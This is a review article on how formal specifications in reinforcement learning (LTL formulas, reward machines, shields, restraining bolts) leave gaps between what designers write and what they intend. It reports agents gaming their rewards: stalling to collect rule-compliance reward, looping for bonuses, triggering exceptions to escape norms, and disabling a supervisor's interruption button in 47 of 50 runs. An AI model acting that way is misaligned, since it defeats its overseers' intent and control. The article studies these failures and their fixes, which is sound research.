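# Specification gaps in temporal-logic, reward-machine and shielding approaches to reinforcement learning

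## How do temporal logic, reward machines and shields tell an agent what to do?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and a person has to write the function that produces it. Formal methods, which computer scientists use to prove properties of hardware and software, give that person ways to state requirements exactly. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences of states, such as "the robot eventually reaches the door". A reward machine is a finite-state machine that gives reward according to what has happened so far. A shield blocks or replaces actions that could break a safety rule. Researchers use these tools separately and together, mostly in small simulated worlds.

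A formal objective can be exact and still require something other than what its designer intended. This difference is called a specification gap. An agent trained on such an objective may show specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted an agent to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. The learning algorithm had worked properly, but the reward did not require the red block to be upright and resting on the blue one.

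That was an ordinary hand-written reward. Temporal logic, reward machines and shields each move part of the designer's work elsewhere, and one small task can show where it goes.

### The office world

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for a policy with the highest expected return. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

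The task comes from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced reward machines. The agent should fetch coffee, bring it to the office square and never step on a decoration. It moves up, down, left or right on a grid that represents an office. It picks up coffee by entering a coffee square, delivers it by entering the office square, and breaks a decoration by stepping on one.

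Logic formulas are built from propositions, which are either true or false, so a grid position has to be translated into propositions before a formula can use it. A labelling function does this by mapping each state to the set of propositions that hold there. Here the propositions are *coffee*, *office* and *decoration*, and a plain stretch of corridor maps to the empty set. A successful trip might produce the sequence ∅, {coffee}, ∅, {office}, called a trace. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, points out that a formula can refer to the environment only through these labels. A formula over these three propositions cannot mention spilled coffee or a colleague standing in the way.

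### The task as a formula

LTL proper concerns infinite sequences. Training episodes end, so many authors use LTLf, the same language read over finite traces. Apart from the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), it has four main operators, which Bacchiani defines position by position along the trace:

- X φ ("next"): there is a next position, and φ holds there.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later position.
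- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first position. The end of the episode matters: X φ is false at the last position whatever φ is, and "eventually" means before time runs out. The coffee task becomes

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration

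The formula means that the agent is at the coffee machine at some point, is at the office at that moment or later, and is never on a decoration.

This short formula settles questions that the English sentence left open. For example, it allows the agent to visit the office without coffee, then fetch the coffee and come back. A designer who objects can add ¬office U coffee ("not at the office until at the coffee machine"), a two-step case of the sequencing pattern in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2021) write the delivery part with an extra "next", F(coffee ∧ X F office), so that the office must come strictly after the coffee. The two versions are equivalent if no square on the map has both labels.

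A program can check such a formula during an episode by rewriting it after every label, a procedure called progression. Once the agent has reached the coffee machine, the formula above becomes F office ∧ G ¬decoration, which is the part of the task that remains.

### The same task as a reward machine

A reward machine keeps the same kind of record, with numbers attached. It has a finite set of states, reads the current label at each step, moves to a next state and pays a reward. The machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues drew for the coffee task in 2018 has four states:

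| Machine state | Label read | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | u₂ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, carrying coffee | office | u₃ | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration, no office | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂, decoration broken | anything | u₂ | 0 |
| u₃, coffee delivered | anything | u₃ | 0 |

The agent earns 1 for a clean delivery and nothing otherwise. A broken decoration costs it the chance of any further reward.

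The learner has to track the reward machine's state as well as its own position. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with the coffee machine to its left and the office to its right. It should go left if it has no coffee and right if it does, but a policy that looks only at its grid square cannot distinguish the two cases. Because the reward depends on history, it is not Markovian in the grid position s alone, but it is Markovian in the pair (s, u), where u is the reward machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that these pairs form a Markov decision process in which every policy earns the same expected reward as in the original problem, so standard learning algorithms apply. Their own algorithm learns a separate table of action values for each machine state. It updates all the tables from each experience, because the machine's rules determine what the same step would have earned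 in any other machine state. With such tables, the algorithm converges in the limit to a policy that is optimal for the machine's reward.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, changes two details. The office transition now requires *office and no decoration*, whereas the 2018 machine gave the reward for *office* regardless of the other labels. Delivery and breakage also both end the episode now. In the 2018 machine, an agent could deliver the coffee, trample a decoration on the way back and keep its reward, although G ¬decoration would then be false. These differences don't matter on the original map if the episode stops at delivery. On another map, or with a longer episode, the formula and the two machines would be three different requirements, each a reasonable translation of the same sentence.

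Designers don't have to build reward machines by hand. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) translate formulas in several languages, including LTLf, into finite automata that accept exactly the traces satisfying the formula. They then turn each automaton into a reward machine by attaching rewards to acceptance. In the worst case, the translation from LTLf takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, though existing tools work well in practice. Reward machines can distinguish only histories that regular expressions can describe, so they cannot, for example, keep an unbounded count of visits to a square.

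### How a shield is built

A shield enforces a rule directly and can leave the reward unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard construction. It works for safety formulas, where every violation shows up after finitely many steps and cannot be repaired later. G ¬decoration is a safety formula, but the delivery clause is not if time is open-ended, because an agent that has not yet delivered the coffee may still do so. In the office, the shield therefore keeps the agent off the decorations, while the agent still has to learn from the reward to deliver the coffee.

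The construction runs as follows.

1. A program translates the safety formula into an automaton with safe and unsafe states. For the office, two states suffice: "all intact", and "something broken", which the label *decoration* triggers.
2. The designer supplies an abstract model of the environment, a finite automaton that must allow everything the real environment can do. Here it is a map of squares and decorations. It can leave out the coffee machine, which has no bearing on safety.
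3. The program combines the two automata into a game. In each round the environment picks the next observation and the agent's side picks an action. The agent's side wins if play never reaches an unsafe state.
4. The program solves the game backwards. It starts from the unsafe states, adds every state from which the environment can force play into the set whatever the agent does, and repeats until the set stops growing. The states left over form the winning region.
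5. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep play inside the winning region, whatever the environment does next.

A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. With a post-posed shield, the designer must also decide whether the agent receives a penalty for a blocked action or the reward earned by the substitute. Either way, the learned policy may still choose unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training.

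When movement is perfectly predictable, the office shield only removes moves that would land on a decoration. A hot-water tank example in the same paper shows more of what solving the game achieves. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must hold each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and the finished shield prevents the valve from being opened above level 93, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could make the tank overflow. This limit follows from the rule and the model together, without anyone having to write it into the rule.

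Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the model is right, the shield never permits a violation and never blocks an action unnecessarily. In the version published in 2018, they tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and a Pac-Man-like maze of 5 by 18 squares. Computing each shield took seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing when the simulation ended. The main downside they name is that someone must supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, reports methods that handle billions of states but describes applications in robotics and driving as recent first steps.

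### The hope behind an exact language

Much of this work started from dissatisfaction with hand-made rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) give the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it clears and so may learn to make messes first. They attribute this to improvised rewards failing to capture the meaning of complex tasks, and propose generating the reward from a temporal-logic formula instead. Their method scores how strongly a trajectory satisfies the formula. The score for "always keep clear of the obstacle" is the smallest margin at any moment, and the score for "eventually reach the goal" is the best value at any moment. When two requirements are joined by "and", the score is the lower of the two. A positive score means the trajectory satisfies the formula.

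Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, argue that a reward that adds up weighted terms is semantically ambiguous because its meaning shifts with the weights, whereas a positive score for a temporal logic formula guarantees that the formula holds. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, turns to LTL for a similar reason, that rewards for high-level goals are hard to get right. Shao adds that someone must still construct a reward from the formula's automaton and decide when, where and how much to reward the agent.

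The guarantee in these papers holds, but it only connects a number to a formula, without ensuring that the formula matches what the designer had in mind. The cleaning robot's fault would disappear if its designer thought to write "never make a mess" and its sensors could detect a mess.

### Where a requirement can be lost

People produce the labels, the formula, the environment model and the reward built from the formula, and a requirement can be lost in any of the four.

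Labelling comes first because formulas, reward machines and shields all depend on it. If someone puts a new vase in the corridor and the labelling function does not mark its square, the agent can break the vase without violating G ¬decoration. Könighofer and colleagues concede that shields have the same limitation, since they can keep the agent out of any state labelled "collision" but cannot make a vision system recognise the object in front of it. Designers often write a separate detector for each proposition. *Do It for HER* (2026) replaces those detectors with arithmetic formulas that a general-purpose solver evaluates. This reduces hand-coding, but a person still has to decide which conditions to express.

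The formula may then be wrong even though every label is right. For example, F coffee ∧ F office ∧ G ¬decoration doesn't capture the coffee task, because an agent can satisfy it by going to the office first and then to the coffee machine. Small mistakes like this are easy to make. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* gives an example meant to keep a mobile robot off an epoxy floor, but its last clause, as printed, is ¬G epoxy, which requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at least once. The prohibition would be G ¬epoxy. A formula can also hold vacuously, which means that one of its clauses has no effect on whether it is satisfied.

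A shield also depends on its environment model, and its guarantee no longer holds when the environment violates the model's assumptions. If the agent always lands on its target square in the model but the real floor is slippery, the shield will permit a move to a square beside a decoration, and the agent can slip onto the decoration.

Finally, one formula is compatible with many reward schemes, which can favour different behaviour. The 2018 machine gives a flat reward of 1 for delivery. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an office world in which the reward starts near 1 and falls towards 0.1 as the agent takes more steps. Yet the task "fetch coffee and bring it to the office" does not require speed. If a designer combines such a speed bonus with a small penalty for each broken decoration, the agent gets the most reward by walking through a decoration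 whenever the shortcut adds more than the penalty removes.

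## What can go wrong when the formula is satisfied or the shield holds?

Even if the labels are right, the formula is the one the designer meant to write, and the trained agent always satisfies it, the agent may still not do what the designer wanted. A standard example is vacuous satisfaction. The formula G(request → F grant) means "every request is eventually granted". An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so the formula holds on any trace with no requests, even if the system would never have granted one.

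### Clauses that never come into play

Bacchiani measured vacuous satisfaction in trained agents. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard test grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Some squares also carry the labels *act* and *reset*, and the formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

The last clause requires an agent that enters *act* to visit *reset* later. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One passes through *act* and then *reset*, while the other never enters *act*. Both satisfy the formula with probability 1 and earn the same task reward, so they match on the two figures researchers usually report.

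To separate the paths, Bacchiani asks whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. The last clause would then amount to G ¬act, which gives a stricter formula, φ* = F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G ¬act. The path that avoids *act* satisfies φ* and the other path does not. If φ is the original formula, the vacuity score of a policy π is

V(π) = Pr(the trace satisfies φ* | the trace satisfies φ)

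A score of 1 means that no successful run needed *reset*, and a score of 0 means that every successful run did. A policy that never succeeds has no score.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents under each of three rewards: the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula; sparse acceptance, which gives a single reward at the end if the whole run satisfied φ; and a shaped reward, which also rewards progress toward satisfying φ during the run. Bacchiani then compared each policy's score with the average score of other trained policies that had nearly the same satisfaction probability and task reward. Under sparse acceptance, 44 of the 50 policies were more vacuous than their matched policies, by 0.237 on average (95% confidence interval 0.145 to 0.325). Under the shaped reward, the average difference was −0.165 (−0.270 to −0.060), so those agents tended to use the reset clause more than their matched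 policies did. For the task reward, the interval included zero.

The two formula-based rewards have the same optimal policies. Each intermediate reward in the shaped version is the change in a running score, and these changes add up to a total that depends only on whether the run satisfied φ. Both rewards therefore rank the two paths equally, and the difference comes from how the learner happens to reach an optimum. FrozenLake was the only environment in the study where the choice of reward had this effect.

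In other environments, the reward had nothing to influence. In Taxi, the agent must deliver a passenger and, if it ever enters a maintenance-warning situation, return to a maintenance location. Every learned policy delivered the passenger and avoided the warning, so the experiment did not test whether any of them would return after a warning. In a version of the office world, agents could go around the decorations without losing anything, so the requirement to always avoid them, G ¬decoration, never constrained any agent.

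Avoiding a trigger may be harmless or even what the designer wanted. A taxi that avoids trouble is arguably better than one that gets into trouble and then follows procedure. The vacuity score shows only that successful runs did not test the clause. That matters if the agent later works somewhere it cannot avoid the trigger, because nobody has seen how it responds. Bacchiani recommends adding tests that force the trigger to occur.

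Finding out whether a clause influenced training at all is harder. Bacchiani proves that weakening the clause, retraining and comparing the two agents can fail to show this, even when the reward matters. If some policy satisfies the full formula with certainty, it is also optimal for the weakened formula, so a difference between the agents may only reflect which optimal policy each one found. The problem looks common. Bacchiani checked 4,526 places where a clause could be weakened in 173 published task specifications, and only 631 passed a first screen for whether the experiment would make sense.

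The same study also contains good evidence for formal objectives. In Safe Interruptibility, a small grid world from DeepMind, the agent can earn more task reward by pressing a button that disables the mechanism a supervisor uses to stop it. Agents trained on the task reward alone pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs. With the formula F goal ∧ G ¬button_pressed, agents avoided it in all 50 runs under either formula-based reward. These agents satisfied the whole formula only half the time, but no policy can do better, because a random interruption can stop an agent that leaves the button alone. Writing the requirement down worked in this case, where the designer knew about the hazard and had a label for it.

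A correct formula can still be too hard to learn from. In a 9×9 grid where the agent must visit coloured squares in order, a sparse reward for acceptance produced no satisfying policy in 28 runs, even with up to two million episodes, while the shaped reward succeeded in all 28. Unlike vacuous success, this failure is visible in the satisfaction rate.

### Winning by breaking an assumption

Engineers can also use synthesis, which computes a controller directly from a formula without any learning. A controller can rarely guarantee anything if its environment may behave arbitrarily, so the designer writes a specification of the form "assumptions imply guarantees". GR(1) is a fragment of LTL for such specifications. Each side may contain starting conditions, rules that hold at every step, and goals of the form GF p, meaning that p holds infinitely often. Synthesis from GR(1) takes far less computation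 than synthesis from full LTL. However, an implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so a controller that can make an assumption false no longer has to reach its own goals.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, give an example with two robots in a maze of six cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | our robot's target | passage | other robot's target |
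| Lower row | other robot's target | passage | our robot's target |

Walls separate the two rows on the left and on the right, so both robots have to change rows through the middle. They cannot share a cell. Our robot starts at the lower right and the other one at the lower left. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting both of its targets, and requires our robot to keep visiting both of its own:

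(GF other_lower_left ∧ GF other_upper_right) → (GF ours_upper_left ∧ GF ours_lower_right)

The designer expects the robots to take turns in the passage. Instead, a synthesis tool called slugs produced a strategy in which our robot waits until the other one has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left cell and stays there forever. The other robot can never return to that target. This makes the assumption false, so the specification holds even though our robot never visits the upper left. According to Majumdar and colleagues, synthesis tools regularly produce strategies like this.

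Their repair requires that, after any finite stretch of any run, the environment still has some way to fulfil its assumptions. A robot that parks on the other robot's target for ever violates this condition. With the condition added, the algorithm produces the turn-taking strategy, and its running time grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis. The condition cannot be written as a clause of the specification, because LTL describes one trace at a time and the condition concerns which other continuations remain possible. For this maze, a designer could add a rule against blocking the cell, but only after noticing the problem.

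Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, look for such problems in advance by replacing the controller's goal with one that nothing can achieve, GF false. If the controller can still win from some position, it must do so by forcing an assumption to fail. In their two-robot example, this check found positions where one robot could trap the other, although the specification assumed that the trapped robot would eventually move. Rewording the assumption removed all these positions. Researchers call a specification well-separated if the controller can never reach a position from which it could force such a failure. Ehlers and Raman concede that their checks cannot detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to do.

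The problem also occurs in more practical robot software. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, synthesise supervisors that choose a robot's next action and react when an action reports success or failure. If an action can fail, the specification needs an assumption about repeated failure, since otherwise the environment could report failure for ever and no controller could guarantee the goal. One candidate, GF(attempt → X success), is too weak because it holds whenever there are infinitely many steps without an attempt. If the supervisor logs each failure before retrying, every attempt can fail without violating the assumption.

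A natural fix is to add a "pending" flag that switches on with the first attempt and stays on until the action succeeds, and to change the assumption to GF(pending → X success). But the supervisor controls whether the action is retried. If it does not retry after a failure, the action never succeeds and the flag stays on forever. The assumption is then false, so the supervisor no longer has to reach the goal, though its step-by-step safety rules still apply.

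In a simulated delivery task, one synthesised supervisor could enter a cycle of three states from which it could not finish the task. In the cycle, it kept trying to place an item and never moved the robot again. The specification was realizable, meaning that some controller could satisfy it, and this supervisor did.

The same flag did no harm in a coffee-maker example, where the specification was also not well-separated but the resulting controller worked. Conner and colleagues therefore also search each finished controller's state graph for cycles from which the goal is unreachable, and their software blocks deployment of any controller that has one. They recommend a different specification, which lets a failed attempt count towards the supervisor's recurring obligation. It produced usable controllers in all six of their comparisons, but its guarantee is weaker because the supervisor has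 to reach its goal only if the failures eventually stop.

The controllers in the maze and delivery examples are synthesised, not learned. A learning agent whose reward depended on the same implication would have the same incentive, because it would earn full reward for blocking the other robot, but the examples do not show that learning agents find such strategies.

### What a shield leaves open

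Shields did well in their first tests. The 2017 version of the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues includes a test on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine with limited oxygen picks up divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and kept it from surfacing when it had enough oxygen and no divers aboard. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored as well as the unshielded one. In a 9×9 grid world with walls and bombs, a shielded agent reached the top reward, while an unshielded agent that faced large penalties for unsafe actions never did. Bacchiani later calculated the exact optimum for the water tank and found that the policy with the highest task reward does not fully comply with the safety formula, so reward alone would not have kept that controller within its rules.

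A shield enforces only the rules it is given. Neither Seaquest rule mentions enemy submarines, so the shield did nothing to prevent collisions with them. The grid-world rule forbids the robot from staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, so a robot that steps off and straight back on still complies.

A safety formula also doesn't require progress, so a parked car satisfies "never crash". In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) describe shields that also keep the agent out of dead ends, which are states from which it can no longer reach the goal. Such a shield cannot make the agent go to the goal, but they prove that the agent will get there if it keeps trying every allowed action in every situation it keeps returning to. The proof sets no limit on how long this may take. It also requires a model with exactly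 the transitions that are possible, whereas a shield that only avoids bad states still works if the model includes extra transitions, as long as none are missing.

The main drawback Alshiekh and colleagues name is the need for a model, which they argue is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the state of the environment. In their construction, a game decides which actions the shield allows, and the shield wins this game automatically as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. The shield then has nothing left to enforce. This is another case of "assumptions imply guarantees", but here the environment breaks the assumption by itself.

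In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) try to repair the shield when an assumption in its specification fails. Their first test is a simulated mine with a water pump. The pump must run after high water and must stay off after methane, because pumping could ignite the gas. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and no action is allowed.

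A monitor watches for broken assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent, and a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption to fit what has just happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether any controller can still meet all the guarantees. If none can, the program weakens the guarantees too, and the tool builds a new shield. In the mine, the pumping rule becomes "pump after high water if there is no methane". Georgescu and colleagues trained agents while the original assumption held and then evaluated them in a mine where it could fail. All rewards are negative because they add up costs:

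| Controller | Success in training | Success in evaluation | Reward in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| Learning agent, no shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | −672 |
| Learning agent, shield with original rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |

The adaptive shield kept its success record with little loss of reward, and the agent did much better than the fixed controller with repaired rules. But "success" here means satisfying the repaired rules, which are weaker than the original ones. Weakening either of the conflicting rules would have removed the contradiction. The researchers chose to weaken the pumping rule because they judged pumping when methane is present to be highly dangerous. An engineer who feared flooding more could have weakened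 the other rule instead.

They also tried to add the goal that high water always clears eventually. No controller could guarantee this, because methane might never go away. They therefore added the assumption that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring. No finite run can prove that assumption false, so the monitor can only warn that such a period is overdue.

The second test again used Seaquest, but the specification now also required the submarine to reach divers at each depth. During evaluation, the oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached a threshold. Success depended only on oxygen, because a shield can keep a rescue possible but cannot enforce it. The shield built from the original specification failed in every run. The adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen every time, after dropping the obligation to rescue divers at two of the depths.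 The agent using it scored 59 on average, compared with 225 under the training conditions. Two standard safe-learning methods without shields also succeeded in every run by playing very cautiously, with scores of about 20.

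## Can an agent exploit the reward attached to a formal rule?

The clearest documented case involves a restraining bolt, a set of LTLf formulas whose rewards a designer adds to an agent's own reward to steer its behaviour. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) tried to make agents follow conditional rules with such bolts. In their experiments, agents prolonged their episodes to collect more of the bolt's reward and got stuck in cycles. They give no figures for how often this happened, but they work out the incentive behind it.

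### Earning reward by stalling

Their test world is a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market across the map. One rule forbids cutting wood:

G(at_tree → ¬extract)

After every step, the bolt checks the formula against the trace so far and gives a reward r if the formula holds. The formula holds vacuously when the merchant is away from trees, so the merchant receives r for every step it spends there, and a longer episode gives it more of these rewards.

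In the worked example, the map has one tree, one rock and one dangerous area where bandits attack. Extracting a resource earns 50 points and selling it earns 100. The merchant starts in the dangerous area and has three options:

| Policy | Discounted reward from the task | Discounted reward from the bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Obey: fight free, mine the ore, sell it | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
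| Disobey: also cut and sell the wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall: make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, then lose 50 points | −50γ¹⁵ | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) |

Obeying beats disobeying if r > 50 + 100γ⁶. With the common discount factor γ = 0.9, r must exceed 103.14. Obeying beats stalling if the five extra payments for stalling are worth less than the task, which requires r < 59.99. No value of r meets both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it for the main task.

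The lower bound assumes that the merchant loses only one payment by cutting the wood. Read literally, an "always" formula stays false for the rest of the episode once the agent has broken it. The disobedient merchant would then lose six payments instead of one. Obeying would beat disobeying for any r above 22.0, so values between 22.0 and 59.99 would work. The proof that no reward works therefore depends on the bolt resuming payment one step after a violation. Under either reading, a reward above 59.99 makes stalling more profitable than obeying.

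### Penalising violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues fix the restraining bolt by penalizing violations. In their normative restraining bolt, the formula describes the forbidden event, F(at_tree ∧ extract), and carries the reward −r. A merchant that stalls no longer gains anything from the rule.

This creates a new problem. An "eventually" formula stays true once the event has happened, so a single violation would bring a penalty at every later step, and the agent would have no reason to avoid further violations. The repaired bolt therefore resets the formula's automaton after each violation. It can also handle permissions by giving a reward of +r that cancels the penalty when an exception applies.

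In one test, the merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5) and surrender its goods if bandits attacked (penalty 120). The map forced it through one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods as required. It then went around a second, although the route through that area offered more resources.

Ciabattoni and Neufeld describe the method's remaining limits in Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). Designers had to find the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a rule changed, and they had no guarantee that the best policy would minimise violations. The 2025 successor, ordered normative restraining bolts, treats each rule as a separate objective with a rank, and an algorithm computes penalties large enough to enforce the ranking. The researchers prove that, if the rules do not conflict, an agent that learns optimal behaviour minimises violations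 over time.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) report in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that this algorithm needed up to 256 GB of memory to find penalties for two rules in a small world. They add that a strict ranking can make inaction optimal again. If avoiding collisions outranks everything else, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Their own method samples many combinations of penalties, trains agents with each and picks the best overall balance between rules and task.

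One experiment tested neural-network agents in a small Pac-Man maze, where eating a ghost earns extra points. Without any rule, agents trained with the DQN algorithm ate 3.7 ghosts per game. With a penalty for eating ghosts, they ate fewer than 0.01 per game. They also won 93% of games instead of 84%, although their average score fell from 1,490 to 869.

Penalties can leave gaps too. In another test, the researchers combined the ban with a conflicting, higher-priority rule that required agents to eat a ghost before the score reached 100. DQN agents broke the higher-priority rule in 41% of games and ate only 0.09 ghosts per game, so in about half the games they neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. They broke neither rule in those games, because failing to eat a ghost became a violation only when the score reached 100, but they won only 18% of all games. These averages do not show whether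 the agents held their scores down or lost early. Agents trained with PPO, a different algorithm for which the researchers had tuned the penalties, ate about one ghost per game and won 82% of games.

The 2026 method also still assumes a correct labelling function. The researchers warn that faulty labels would produce undeserved penalties or miss real violations.

### Bringing about the exception

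A penalty has no effect if the agent can first make the forbidden action permissible. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*. The agent follows the formal rule but uses a loophole to escape its purpose. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) compares it to adopting a dog during a Covid-19 lockdown to get around the restrictions on going outside.

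In the thesis's Pac-Man example, the agent may not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Since eating ghosts also earns points, the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Alcaraz argues this from the incentives and does not measure how strongly they affect Pac-Man agents, but does report norm avoidance in experiments with the thesis's own agents.

The norms here are defeasible rules, not plain LTL formulas. A defeasible rule applies by default and gives way when an exception "defeats" it. Alcaraz's definition concerns actions that would break the rule if no exception applied, and in effect allows two excuses for them:

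- Something outside the agent's control defeated the rule, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the rule itself while pursuing another goal by compliant means, and could not have reached that goal without defeating the rule.

An action is norm avoidance if neither excuse applies to it. The printed definition requires both excuses to clear an action, but the thesis's test cases make sense only if one is enough.

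Alcaraz proposes three lexicographic remedies, in which the agent ranks its concerns, keeps the actions that do best on the first, and uses later concerns only to break ties. The simplest, Lex, ranks avoiding violations first, avoiding the use of exceptions the agent brought about second, and the task reward third. An agent counts as having brought about an exception if another available action would have made it less likely. Lex-C adds two concerns before the task reward: reaching as many goals as possible and relying on exceptions as little as possible. Lex-O also doesn't count the use of an exception against the agent if the exception arose while the agent was properly pursuing another goal.

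Alcaraz compared these remedies with a policy that only maximises reward, in six small decision problems where every action has a certain outcome:

| Situation | Behaviour Alcaraz counts as correct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's road and there is no detour | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road but a longer detour exists | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
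| A household may buy grid energy only if it uses too little from a shared pool | Use the right amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The household uses less because it shares energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if late, and waiting brings in more passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting at a busy stop also serves a second goal | Wait, then keep to the speed limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

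Lex-O gets all six right, but Alcaraz wrote both the definition and the answers, and concedes that readers may disagree about the neighbours. Lex-C and Lex-O also need more information than Lex does, because the designer has to specify which steps complete a goal.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

A reward machine can also reward an agent for repeatedly undoing and redoing part of a task. In a constructed example, the coffee task has an added bin next to the coffee machine. If the agent enters the bin's square while carrying coffee, it throws the coffee away and the reward machine returns from "carrying coffee" to "no coffee yet". Delivering the coffee earns 1 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for picking up coffee.

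Suppose the office is four moves from the coffee machine and γ = 0.9. Counting from the first pick-up, the agent can earn

- 0.2 + 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.86 by delivering the coffee, or
- 0.2 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) ≈ 1.05 by moving back and forth between the coffee machine and the bin.

If episodes have no time limit, the best policy never delivers, because the agent can keep repeating a transition that earns a bonus. The machine still tracks the task correctly.

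Potential-based shaping removes this incentive. The designer assigns each machine state u a number Φ(u), called its potential, and replaces the bonus with γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) whenever the machine goes from u to u′, including when it stays in the same state. Let Φ be 0 for "no coffee yet" and for the end of the episode, and 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.222 for "carrying coffee". Picking up coffee still earns 0.2, but throwing it away one step later gives a reward of −0.222, which is −0.2 after discounting, so the loop earns nothing in total.

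The same cancellation happens on every path. In the sum of the discounted shaping rewards, the potential of the starting state remains, and every other potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent cannot change the remaining term, so delivery is again the best policy, with a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 from the first pick-up. The potential has to be zero at the end of the episode, or an agent could stop while carrying coffee and keep part of the bonus. Shaping also does not change the machine's basic reward, so it would not help if the designer had put the repeatable reward there.

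### Can any formula be turned into a safe reward?

A more careful designer could avoid the mistakes in these examples. A further question is whether a general method could turn any LTL formula into a reward without creating a new gap. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Since a learning agent does not know the environment's transition probabilities, the translation cannot depend on them.

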